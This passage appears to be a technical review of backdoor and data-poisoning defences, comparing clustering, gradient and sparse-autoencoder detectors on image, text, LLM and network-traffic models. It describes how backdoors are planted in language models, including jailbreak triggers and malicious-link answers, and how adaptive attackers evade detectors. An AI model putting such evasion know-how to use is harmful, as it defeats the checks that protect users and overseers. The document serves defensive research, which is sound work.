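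Abad and colleagues ran 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones) and ViT-B/16. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which adds one pattern computed to mislead the network. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5 to 20 per cent, and some runs used no poisoned data. The whole project took about 3,000 runs and more than 170 days of computing time.

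The attacks themselves worked better on some networks than on others. The table gives average success rates on CIFAR-100 without any defence.

| | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.3% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Blend | 49.6% | 51.2% | 37.0% | 99.5% |
| WaNet | 45.3% | 47.9% | 34.2% | 45.5% |
| AdvDoor | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| Narcissus | 82.4% | 84.0% | 61.3% | 47.2% |
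| Accuracy with no attack | 79.1% | 76.9% | 72.4% | 91.1% |

If Blend had a 50 per cent success rate after a defence, that would be a large reduction on ViT-B/16 but almost none on ResNet-18. The transformer's accuracy of 91.1 per cent suggests that it was pre-trained on a larger dataset, since vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-100 usually do much worse. If so, differences between ViT-B/16 and the convolutional networks may be due to pre-training as well as architecture.

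The effectiveness of several defences depended strongly on the network architecture. Trap and Replace, which is designed to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace, cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 from 75 to about 7 per cent on DenseNet-121, but only from 77 to about 51 per cent on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences preserved accuracy on the convolutional networks but reduced it considerably on the transformer.

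Two of the 16 defences, spectral signatures and compatibility clustering, are especially relevant to feature clustering. Compatibility clustering groups training samples by whether training on some helps the network classify the others. Training on some pictures of dogs helps a network classify other pictures of dogs, but training on genuine 1s does little to help it label a patched 7 as a 1. Poisoned samples should therefore form their own group, even if their features overlap with those of clean samples.

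Abad and colleagues found that both methods often preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working. The averages below are calculated from their CIFAR-100 results across all the attacks, networks and non-zero poisoning rates.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 74.9% |
| Compatibility clustering | 74.2% | 67.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.0% | 53.3% |

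Neither spectral signatures nor compatibility clustering reduced attack success by more than a few percentage points, and spectral signatures also lowered accuracy by over 20 points. The averages are only roughly comparable because some runs failed and the attacks have unequal weight. But BadNets still worked 93.8 per cent of the time after compatibility clustering, so the failure isn't limited to unusual attacks.

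On ImageNet-1K, compatibility clustering did not finish within ten hours. After spectral signatures was applied, accuracy was 14 to 16 per cent at poisoning rates of 0.5 to 5 per cent, and the backdoor worked 84 to 98 per cent of the time. When an attack relabels images into a single class, even a 0.5 per cent poisoning rate means that 83 per cent of the images in that class are poisoned. However, accuracy was 0.1 per cent with no poison, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Something other than the poison must have caused this, perhaps the number of images removed or the retraining.

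Filtering the training data can work at this scale. Metasift, which selects a subset of the data that it classifies as clean, reduced attack success on ImageNet-1K to about 1 per cent or less on all four networks and kept accuracy between 66 and 80 per cent. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy after Metasift was below 13 per cent. Accuracy differed much more between the two datasets than between networks on ImageNet-1K.

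Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably understates how well several of them can perform. Default settings are a realistic test of the software, since a defender with no knowledge of the attack would struggle to tune it, but they are a weaker test of the underlying idea. For example, a default removal limit chosen for ten classes could make spectral signatures fail on 100 classes even if the poison stood out clearly in the features.

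Chance also affected the results. Abad and colleagues ran one CIFAR-100 experiment, using BadNets and ResNet-18, ten times. For more than half of the defences, attack success after the defence was applied varied considerably between runs.

### Vision transformers and pre-trained features

The ViT-B/16 runs don't show how well the features separated poisoned images from clean ones. Detectors designed for transformers mostly use other signals. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) describes a method that randomly drops or shuffles pieces of an input and counts how often the predicted label changes. It flags the input if dropping pieces changes the label unusually often, or if shuffling them changes it unusually rarely.

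*DetectViT* (2026) compares attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that set how much each token draws on the others. Its signal tends to be strongest in the deeper layers, but Karayalçin and colleagues found that some triggers reached the summary token relatively early. No single layer is therefore an obvious choice for a clustering detector.

Pre-training may matter as much as architecture, because developers commonly fine-tune vision transformers that were pre-trained on other data. *ASSET* reports that feature-based detectors lose much of their accuracy in this setting, because poisoned samples stand out less than they do in a network trained from scratch. If the defender trains only the last layer, for example, the features come from a network that never learned the trigger, so training cannot amplify the trigger's signal in them. The attack can still work if the existing features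 respond to the trigger enough for the last layer to use it.

The same paper also tested self-supervised encoders, networks that learn features from unlabelled images. Some learn to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image, and others learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. An attacker can poison these unlabelled images before anyone trains a classifier on the encoder's features.

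Feature clustering loses two advantages when the images have no labels. The defender can't examine one class at a time, and training doesn't force the network to treat a patched 7 as a 1. When the researchers adapted existing detectors to use an encoder's features, none found more than 26 per cent of the poisoned images on average.

Weak attacks could explain part of this failure. Several older triggers worked less than 10 per cent of the time against self-supervised encoders on CIFAR-10, even when half of the images in the target category carried them. A newer attack that alters an image's frequency components succeeded much more often with only 10 per cent of the target category poisoned. Average detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without the success rate of each attack.

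*ASSET*'s detector did far better on both fine-tuned networks and encoders. It alternates between two training steps: the first uses trusted images to push the network's output scores for each image towards the same value, and the second pushes the scores for suspicious training images apart. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean images, but poisoned images undergo only the second, so their outputs become different. The detector therefore creates a separation instead of relying on one that ordinary training produces. It needs trusted images, but they can be unlabelled.

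### Compressed networks

Developers often quantise a network before using it, which means they store its weights with less precision to make it smaller. With b bits per weight, a common method replaces each weight w with s × round(w/s), where s is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. Eight bits allow 256 different values and four bits allow 16.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five defences on ResNet-18 models before and after compression. They added a 3 × 3 white square to CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. At full precision, only Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors. For each class, this method searches for the smallest trigger that sends all inputs to that class, and it flags classes whose trigger is unusually small. It doesn't cluster features. At eight bits, Neural Cleanse detected neither backdoor, although attack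 success stayed above 99 per cent. At four bits, it detected only the GTSRB backdoor.

Pandey and Ye conclude that eight-bit compression defeated all the defences, but activation clustering and spectral signatures had already failed at full precision, so the experiment can't show that compression harmed those two. Their published procedure also gives each defence only the model and a clean dataset. If they followed it exactly, activation clustering and spectral signatures had no poisoned samples to find.

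Eight-bit compression probably did not change the features that a clustering detector would examine, either. By default, the PyTorch function that Pandey and Ye used compresses fully connected layers but not convolutional ones, and ResNet-18's only fully connected layer comes after those features. Even if compression did change them, a defender who has the training data could run the detector at full precision and compress the network afterwards.

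### Detectors trained on other models

Some detectors learn from examples of whole models instead of clustering training samples. Their designers train many clean and backdoored models, then train a classifier to tell them apart by their outputs for a chosen set of inputs. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that such detectors can fail completely on a new architecture. On GTSRB, a detector called MNTD had an AUROC of 0.976 for the simple convolutional network it was trained on, but between 0.47 and 0.55 for three other architectures, which is about the same as guessing.

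Detection can be less accurate on unseen architectures because different architectures produce different patterns of outputs for the same inputs, even without a backdoor. Yang, Luo and colleagues added layers that transform the outputs before classification, and trained them so that another network could not identify the architecture from the transformed outputs. This improved AUROC on unseen architectures by up to 42.5 per cent.

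Feature clustering should be less vulnerable to this problem, because it finds new clusters for each network instead of reusing a boundary learned from other models. But it does reuse settings, such as the number of reduced dimensions, the silhouette threshold and FLARE's stability threshold. Those settings could fail on a new architecture even if its features separate poisoned samples from clean ones well.

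## Text classifiers, language models and security data

Text allows different triggers from images and gives a detector different groups to examine. An attacker can insert a rare word such as "cf", add a whole sentence, or rewrite a text with a particular sentence structure or in the style of the Bible. Rewriting leaves no fixed string of words for a defender to find.

A text classifier assigns class labels, so a defender can cluster the training samples one class at a time, as Chen and colleagues did with film reviews. But a language model fine-tuned to answer questions has a different answer for almost every training sample, so there are no classes to separate the samples by. Security data pose another problem, because many malware and network classifiers are built from decision trees, which have no hidden layer from which to extract features for clustering.

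### CUBE: clustering texts by class

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, proposed a clustering method for text classifiers called CUBE. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model on the suspect data and record its last hidden state for each text.
2. Reduce these features to ten dimensions with UMAP.
3. Cluster them with HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm that FLARE also uses.
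4. For each label, keep the largest cluster and discard everything else.
5. Train the final classifier on the remaining texts.

Unlike the 35 per cent limit in some versions of activation clustering, this rule can remove a large poisoned cluster if the clean texts form a larger one. But it also removes any clean subgroup that HDBSCAN separates from the main cluster.

Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on film reviews (SST-2), toxic posts (HSOL) and news stories in four categories (AG's News). They poisoned 10 per cent of each training set, choosing texts at random from all classes. If the classes were equal in size, poisoned texts would make up about 18 per cent of the target class in a two-class dataset and 31 per cent in AG's News. The final classifier was BERT-base, but CUBE took its features from another language model, RoBERTa-base. They chose this model to help with the structure and style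 triggers.

Without a defence, the backdoors worked between 70 and 100 per cent of the time. The table shows attack success after CUBE and, in brackets, after removing exactly the poisoned texts.

| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 15.9% (12.3%) | 100.0% (7.8%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Added sentence | 24.0% (15.4%) | 5.0% (8.0%) | 0.6% (0.5%) |
| Sentence structure | 45.6% (32.5%) | 10.5% (7.7%) | 5.7% (5.0%) |
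| Biblical style | 22.4% (29.0%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 4.7% (5.0%) |

The figures in brackets matter because rewriting a text can change its meaning. Even with every poisoned text removed, the SST-2 classifier gave the attacker's label to about a third of the restructured reviews. Most of the 45.6 per cent that remained after CUBE is therefore probably not due to the backdoor.

CUBE filtered almost perfectly in most tests but failed completely on the rare-word trigger in HSOL. The same kind of trigger caused no such problem on the other two datasets. The poisoned HSOL texts more likely ended up in the same cluster as the clean ones than in a separate cluster that CUBE kept. If CUBE had kept a cluster of only poisoned texts, the classifier would have lost the clean examples of one class, but its accuracy was still 95.1 per cent.

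Four earlier text defences left the sentence-structure backdoor working at least 88 per cent of the time on every dataset. CUBE did better against such triggers but lowered accuracy, by about three percentage points on AG's News for the structure and style triggers. A perfect filter caused no loss there, so CUBE must have discarded useful clean texts.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a repair method that estimates the trigger from the texts CUBE flags. The paper evaluates detection and repair only together, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged texts were poisoned.

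### Clustering without class labels

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, replaced the class label with a comparison across the whole training set. Their method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients, which show how each sample would change the model's weights. It needs no training on the poisoned data:

1. For each question and answer, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output matrix, which converts features into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary.
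2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which re-expresses the gradient as a sum of waves, and keep the lowest-frequency sixty-fourth of the result.
3. Reduce this to 32 numbers with PCA.
4. Divide the whole training set into two clusters by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups.
5. Discard the smaller cluster.

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B with three inserted triggers: rare words, a sentence, and a combination of words in different parts of the prompt. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with CUBE on Llama-2-7B and added a Biblical-style trigger. Both groups used four question-answering datasets with 3,401 to 5,000 training samples, of which 10 per cent were poisoned. In each poisoned sample, an invitation to click a malicious link followed the correct answer.

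In Zhao and colleagues' tests, CUBE caught at least 98.2 per cent of the poisoned samples and GraCeFul between 88.5 and 100 per cent. The papers report the true-positive rate R and the F1 score F, from which the false-positive rate at 10 per cent poison is

(2R/F − R − 1) / 9.

The table compares the false-positive rates calculated this way with the share of samples each method flagged when none were poisoned. It also includes GradSentry, Zhao and colleagues' method, which does not use clustering.

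| Dataset | CUBE, 10% poison | CUBE, no poison | GraCeFul, 10% poison | GraCeFul, no poison | GradSentry, 10% poison | GradSentry, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.0% to 22.7% | 20.6% | 0% | 47.5% | 8.0% to 9.6% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8% to 37.7% | 33.8% | 0% | 4.3% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 21.7% to 48.1% | 43.2% | 0% | 22.4% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 9.1% to 41.7% | 8.8% | 0% | 8.3% | 0.5% to 0.6% | 0.6% |

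CUBE often flagged about as many clean samples when the data contained poisoned samples as when it did not. Most of these errors therefore probably come from ordinary subgroups of questions, which CUBE discards because they lie outside the largest cluster. The share of clean samples flagged can also vary greatly between similar experiments. With the added-sentence trigger on NQ, CUBE flagged 9.1 per cent of clean samples in Zhao and colleagues' test, but Wu and colleagues' results imply that it flagged 65.6 per cent.

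GraCeFul produced no false positives when 10 per cent of the samples were poisoned, but it always divides the data in two and discards the smaller part. On unpoisoned WebQA data, this removed nearly half of the samples. If more than half of the samples are poisoned, it should discard the clean ones instead. Zhao and colleagues found that average F1 scores for CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50 per cent or less above that level of poisoning.

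### Triggers and answers

GraCeFul and GradSentry performed similarly on all the triggers, but this doesn't show that they detect the triggers themselves. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient for one sample as

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ,

where pₜ contains the model's predicted probability for each possible token at position t, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ contains the features at that position. Every poisoned answer ends with the same text, which adds similar terms to the gradient whatever the trigger. GraCeFul's clusters may therefore reflect the shared answer more than the trigger. Neither group tested an attack whose poisoned answers had no wording in common.

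GradSentry scores each sample separately. It calculates the 16 largest singular values of a portion of the gradient matrix, which measure the matrix's strength along its main directions. It divides each by their sum to obtain p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.

The score is 0 if all the strength lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly. GradSentry then looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between them. If there are no clear peaks, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

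GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and at average poisoning rates from 1 to 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that poisoned samples have high scores because the model must learn both the task and the backdoor from them. Answer length could also explain the high scores. The added link makes every poisoned answer longer, and a longer answer can spread the gradient over more directions because the gradient contains one term per token. If length is the cause, GradSentry could fail on datasets whose clean answers are long. Comparing clean and poisoned answers of equal length would test this.

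Gradient-based detection also depends on which layer the gradients come from. When Wu and colleagues took them from an adapter (a small set of added weights) in the first layer, the backdoor still worked 60 to 99 per cent of the time after filtering. Gradients from an adapter in the last layer filtered about as well as those from the output matrix. With gradients from one weight matrix in a middle layer, GradSentry flagged every sample, clean or poisoned. This failure came from the automatic threshold, since the scores separated the samples well enough for the best possible threshold to give an F1 score of 95.4 per cent.

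*TCAP* (2026) uses a different feature for models that take both images and text. It groups samples by how much attention the network's attention heads give to the system instructions, then selects the heads that separate the samples best and combines their votes on each sample.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) covers models that reason through internal vectors instead of written words. Without examples of the trigger, AUROC was 0.086 for k-means and 0.001 for a score based on distance from the average. Because these values are far below the chance level of 0.5, the features distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones, but the detectors scored the clean inputs as more anomalous.

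### A classifier built on sparse-autoencoder features

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different backdoors activate the same internal features. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures the strength of one learned direction, which is often easier to interpret than a single activation.

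Their detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples, and it does no clustering. It also screens prompts sent to a finished model, whereas CUBE and GraCeFul screen training samples. It works as follows:

1. Give the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and find the ten autoencoder features whose average activation changes most.
2. Train a classifier on these ten features to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones. The training examples all come from one "jailbreak" backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests.
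3. Apply the classifier unchanged to copies of the model with other backdoors, such as one that makes it refuse harmless requests or one that makes it misjudge the sentiment of a text.

Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier, and the reported average for each model matches the better of the two. These averages include the jailbreak backdoor used for training, which the last column leaves out.

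| Model | Reported average AUROC | Average on the five other backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.725 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.558 |

The classifier transfers to unseen backdoors in most of these models, but only moderately well. On Llama 3.1, its AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 depending on the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues chose AUROC because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and they don't report true- or false-positive rates.

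The experiment repeats the same procedure on six models. Each model has its own autoencoder, so a feature learned for Qwen3 has no direct counterpart in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1. The results therefore don't show that one classifier can transfer between model families.

There is stronger evidence that the backdoors share some features. On Qwen3-8B, suppressing one feature identified using other backdoors reduced the success of the sentiment attack by 96 per cent. But the classifier did little better than chance (AUROC 0.523) when Mahmoud and colleagues planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the model's weights. The shared features also did not control a backdoor that the model had learned from a broad pattern in its training data.

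Clean-label attacks may be another exception. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined the 60 autoencoder features that contributed most to each of several backdoors in Gemma-2-9B. For attacks that changed labels, 27 to 35 of these features became strongly active only when the poisoned model received a triggered input. For clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 did, and more features were also active on ordinary inputs. Clean-label poison might therefore be harder to separate by clustering, although the paper did not test this.

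Defences that worked against changed-label attacks often failed against clean-label attacks, and vice versa. On Llama-3.1-8B, a defence called CRoW reduced the average success rate of changed-label attacks to 15.6 per cent, but clean-label attacks still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. RepGuard showed the opposite pattern, with success rates of 91.7 per cent for changed-label attacks and 30.6 per cent for clean-label attacks.

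*Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that autoencoder methods also usually need an example of a backdoor, and describes a monitoring method that doesn't. This method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of prompts that used a backdoor, with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent. It doesn't use clustering either, and it was tested on different models and backdoors, so its results aren't directly comparable with Mahmoud and colleagues'.

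### Network traffic and malware

Attackers who target security classifiers often use clean-label attacks. They add a trigger to harmless files or network traffic labelled "benign", so that malicious data with the same trigger may later pass as benign.

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, designed a defence for this case. It clusters the measurements that describe each sample, so it also works for decision trees:

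1. Use a decision tree to find the measurements that matter most for classification. Severi and colleagues kept 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for Windows programs.
2. Cluster the benign-labelled samples on these measurements with OPTICS, a density-based algorithm that can find clusters of different densities.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious samples.
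4. Calculate the model's average loss on each remaining cluster, add the 5 per cent of clusters with the lowest losses to the training data, and train again.
5. Stop after including 80 per cent of the clusters. Discard the rest, or replace their most important measurements with values taken from the accepted samples.

The selection in the first step relies on the assumption that the attacker must influence the same measurements that the classifier uses. The loss test then finds clusters that the current model predicts poorly. A model that has not learned the backdoor should have a high loss on poisoned samples, because their trigger makes them resemble malicious data but they are labelled "benign".

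Severi and colleagues tested network-traffic classifiers built from decision trees and from neural networks, with poisoning rates of up to 5 per cent. After they discarded the suspicious clusters, a trigger that directly set the important measurements worked at most 6.45 per cent of the time. The final classifiers had average F1 scores of between 86 and 97 per cent for detecting malicious traffic and wrongly flagged 0.02 to 0.21 per cent of benign traffic. These figures don't show how many clean training samples the defence removed.

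More of the poison survived when the attacker generated triggers that resembled normal traffic, but that attack was weaker, so the surviving poison did less harm. The fixed 80 per cent limit discards a fifth of the clusters even when the data are clean.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, clustered the contributions of individual measurements to a neural network's decision. Their network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. For any one sample, such a network behaves like a simple weighted sum, so the contribution of measurement j to the decision on sample i is

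φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼxᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the measurement and βᵢⱼ is its effective weight for that sample. If the trigger is a fixed value of one measurement, that measurement should make a similar, unusually large contribution in every triggered sample.

Høyheim and colleagues reduced these contributions with kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can capture curved patterns, and clustered them with HDBSCAN. They compared each cluster's average contributions with those of the largest cluster and ranked the measurements by the difference. An analyst decides whether the highest-ranked measurements indicate a backdoor or a legitimate pattern, so the error rate depends partly on the analyst's judgement.

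Their test used about 1.9 million records of simulated network traffic and a small neural network with 121 inputs. The trigger was a chosen value in the packets' "time to live" field, which limits how far a packet can travel. The method found the backdoor with only 1 per cent of the samples poisoned. This is an easier case than Severi and colleagues' clean-label attacks, because the attacker changed the label of each poisoned record and used a fixed trigger.

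### Tests of transfer and new settings

Only Mahmoud and colleagues directly tested a trained detector on unseen backdoors, and their classifier transferred within each base model but not between them. The clustering methods use no prior information about triggers, so every test of them uses an unseen trigger. Cui and colleagues' tests are the most informative about new text triggers because they range from single words to style. They also show that one language model's features can protect another, since CUBE used RoBERTa's features to filter the data before BERT was trained on them.

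The evidence from generative models is narrower. Wu et al. and Zhao et al. changed the trigger but kept the same malicious answer. Zhao et al. also plotted GradSentry's scores for six other language models, and poisoned samples scored higher than clean ones in all of them. But the best threshold was about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral and often about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Their tests of full fine-tuning add little because the detection results are identical to those for adapters, as one would expect if the gradients in both cases come from the same model before training.

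In the security studies, Severi and colleagues tested their defence with a less conspicuous trigger and two types of classifier, which gives some evidence of how well it handles such changes. Høyheim and colleagues applied clustering to a new kind of data but used only one trigger field and one network design, so their experiment doesn't test transfer.

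## Attackers who know the detector

In 2018, Chen and colleagues wrote of activation clustering that they saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", but added that "further work is warranted". They argued that the attacker supplies training samples but the defender chooses the network's architecture and training settings. To evade detection, the poisoned samples would have to produce activations like those of the target class whatever the defender chose.

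Chen and colleagues discussed a possible approach based on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, computed changes that mislead a network. They expected a network trained on such images to overfit to the changes, so the backdoor might not work on new images. The attacker could instead compute changes for each image at test time, but would then need access to the model and give up the convenience of a fixed trigger such as a sticker.

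These objections don't rule out other approaches. Qi and colleagues later showed that poisoned data alone can suppress the separation in the features enough to defeat four detectors of this kind.

### Average and worst-case performance

Most of the experiments described so far measure how well a detector handles attacks that already existed. An attacker who knows the detector chooses the attack afterwards, so the relevant figure is the detector's worst result,

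min TPR(a), over all attacks a in A,

where TPR(a) is the true-positive rate on attack a, and A contains every attack that the attacker can carry out and that still produces a working backdoor. A detector that catches 20 published attacks has a high minimum over those 20. The minimum over A could still be zero, and adding more attacks of a similar kind wouldn't reveal it. Many published attacks aim to hide the trigger from people, which has little to do with how far apart the features lie.

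*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If a detector flags models that respond to an unusually small trigger, an attacker who knows this can use a larger one. The detector did catch earlier attacks, but that depended on attackers having no reason to avoid small triggers.

Abad and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker had been considered for about 58 per cent of the defences they surveyed. That figure doesn't show how demanding the tests were. In a demanding test, the attack targets the quantity the detector measures, and the evaluators confirm that the backdoor still works. It also helps if someone other than the detector's designers creates the attack, because designers have less incentive to break their own method.

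### Control of the data and control of training

An attacker who controls only data influences the features indirectly, through what the defender's network learns from the samples. The defender can change the architecture, the training settings or the detector after the data arrive. For example, Qi and colleagues found that random flips and crops during training exposed the poison in Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack.

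An attacker who controls training can influence the features directly by adding a loss term that penalises differences between poisoned and clean features. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can even produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one.

A detector that fails against a malicious trainer might therefore still work against someone who can only submit images. Success against a malicious trainer could be stronger evidence that a detector works, if the attack made good use of the trainer's extra control.

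### CCA-UD against three attacks

CCA-UD clusters the images in each class and tests whether a cluster's features cause misclassification. It assumes that the attacker controls only the data. Guo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary patch, a source-specific patch and a warping trigger. On average, it found 99.6 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of the clean ones. Poisoned images made up 9.6 to 45 per cent of the target class, and none of the three attacks was designed to evade CCA-UD.

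*LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) reported much less favourable results from a later test. It ran CCA-UD and several other defences against Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack and two attacks that Qi and colleagues had designed to reduce latent separation. The test again used CIFAR-10, but with EfficientNetV2, a more recent convolutional network. The backdoors worked on 86.4, 84.4 and 66.1 per cent of triggered images respectively. Each cell below gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate.

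| Detector | Source-specific attack | Qi and colleagues' blended attack | Qi and colleagues' patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA-UD | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Beatrix | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.6% |
| Confusion Learning | 100% / 0% | 78.6% / 58.9% | 66.0% / 28.1% |
| LFPD | 100% / 0.3% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.2% |

For every method, the researchers picked the threshold with the largest gap between the true- and false-positive rates, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which images were poisoned. Even so, no threshold for CCA-UD did better than flagging nothing, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain its zeros.

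The clustering step probably failed first. If a fraction e of a cluster is poisoned and the trigger shifts the features by a vector t, the cluster's average shifts by about e × t. This is the whole of t if the cluster is fully poisoned, but only 3 per cent of it if 3 per cent of the cluster is poisoned, and so small a shift is unlikely to change how the network classifies other images. The misclassification test may therefore be sound but miss the attack because the clustering did not isolate the poisoned images.

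Wei Guo is the first author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with CCA-UD probably didn't cause the poor result. But the second paper also promotes a new method, and it used the default settings for the older ones. The two tests used different networks, image sizes and amounts of poison as well as different attacks, so they don't show how much of the drop from 99.6 per cent to zero comes from the attacks' design.

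Confusion Learning doesn't rely on separate clusters. It adds randomly labelled clean images to the training set, which disrupts learning of the ordinary task more than learning of the backdoor. It then uses the resulting network to find the poisoned images. The method worked perfectly on the source-specific attack, where the trigger was clearly visible, but discarded more than half of the clean images in one of the other tests.

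LFPD, the new method, changes the training so that the separation returns:

1. Find ten corners in each image, which are points where brightness changes sharply in more than one direction.
2. Compare the small regions around the corners of two images, and count how many match closely.
3. During training, add a penalty on the distance between the features of very similar images. Trusted images determine how similar two images must be.
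4. Model the features of each class's trusted images as a Gaussian distribution, and flag training images that are unlikely under it.

Images that carry the same trigger tend to have matching regions, so the penalty pulls their features together. After the defender trained the model to forget the flagged images, the three backdoors worked on 0.1, 4.8 and 6.3 per cent of triggered images. The LFPD results show that a defender who controls training can sometimes recover a separation that an attacker has suppressed. But the three attacks predate LFPD and so were not designed to evade it, which makes them no harder a test of LFPD than ordinary attacks were of CCA-UD.

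### AGPD and FLARE

Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD against Qi and colleagues' blended attack at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. AGPD compares the directions of gradients instead of the positions of features. DTD is a set of texture photographs in 47 classes.

| Dataset | Attack success rate | SCAn, true-positive rate | AGPD, true-positive rate | AGPD, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
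| CIFAR-10 | 66.2% | 99.2% | 89.3% | 0.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.4% | 47.2% | 99.96% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 80.4% | 50.7% | 93.4% | 0.2% |
| DTD | 85.7% | 77.1% | 100% | 1.2% |

AGPD's results are good, but the attack was a much weaker test than its origin suggests. On CIFAR-10, SCAn found 99.2 per cent of the poisoned images from the activations alone, so the attack had not hidden them from feature-based detection. Even spectral signatures flagged about 1,220 poisoned images and only about 210 clean ones.

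The likely reason is the amount of poison, which made up half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and about 95 per cent of it on Tiny ImageNet. An attacker trying to escape notice would have little reason to use so much. In a separate test on 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, SCAn identified the target class less than 20 per cent of the time when the poisoning rate was 1 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also tried lower rates. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, AGPD still found around 90 per cent of the poison under most of the attacks they compared, but most of those attacks were not adaptive.

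Qi and colleagues designed the attack to make activations alike, whereas AGPD measures gradients. The test therefore shows that AGPD can withstand an attack designed for older detectors, but Yuan and colleagues report no attack on the gradient directions. Detecting 89.3 per cent of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 would also leave about 530 in the training set, more than the 150 that several ordinary backdoors needed in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

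FLARE combines activations from many layers, so an attack that merges poisoned and clean features only in the last hidden layer might not defeat it. Guo and colleagues found that CCA-UD performed about equally well on every layer they tried against ordinary attacks, which suggests that the two kinds of features are often separated in more than one layer. An attacker who plans for FLARE might still be able to remove that separation from every layer. The 22 attacks in FLARE's main results combine known triggers with several labelling schemes, so they test it against a broad range of attacks but not against one designed to evade it.

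### BARBIE: influence instead of distance

BARBIE, a detector by Zhang and colleagues, examines a trained model instead of searching for clusters of training samples. It measures how strongly one set of features can override another, because the trigger must change the network's output even if an attack places poisoned features close to clean ones.

Let rᵢ and rⱼ be feature vectors that the network assigns to classes i and j. BARBIE mixes them as

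(1 − λ)rᵢ + λrⱼ

and finds the smallest λ at which the network's answer becomes j. This value is the relative competition score from i to j. A low score means that a small share of rⱼ is enough to take over the answer.

The calculation is simple if the rest of the network is one linear layer and no third class interferes. Suppose rᵢ gives class i a lead of a over class j, and rⱼ gives class j a lead of b over class i. In the mixture, class i leads by (1 − λ)a − λb, which reaches zero at

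λ = a / (a + b).

In a hypothetical example where both leads are 6, the score is 0.5, and it falls to 0.25 if a backdoor raises b to 18. The score depends on how strongly the features push the network towards an answer, so two vectors can lie close together and still influence the answer very differently.

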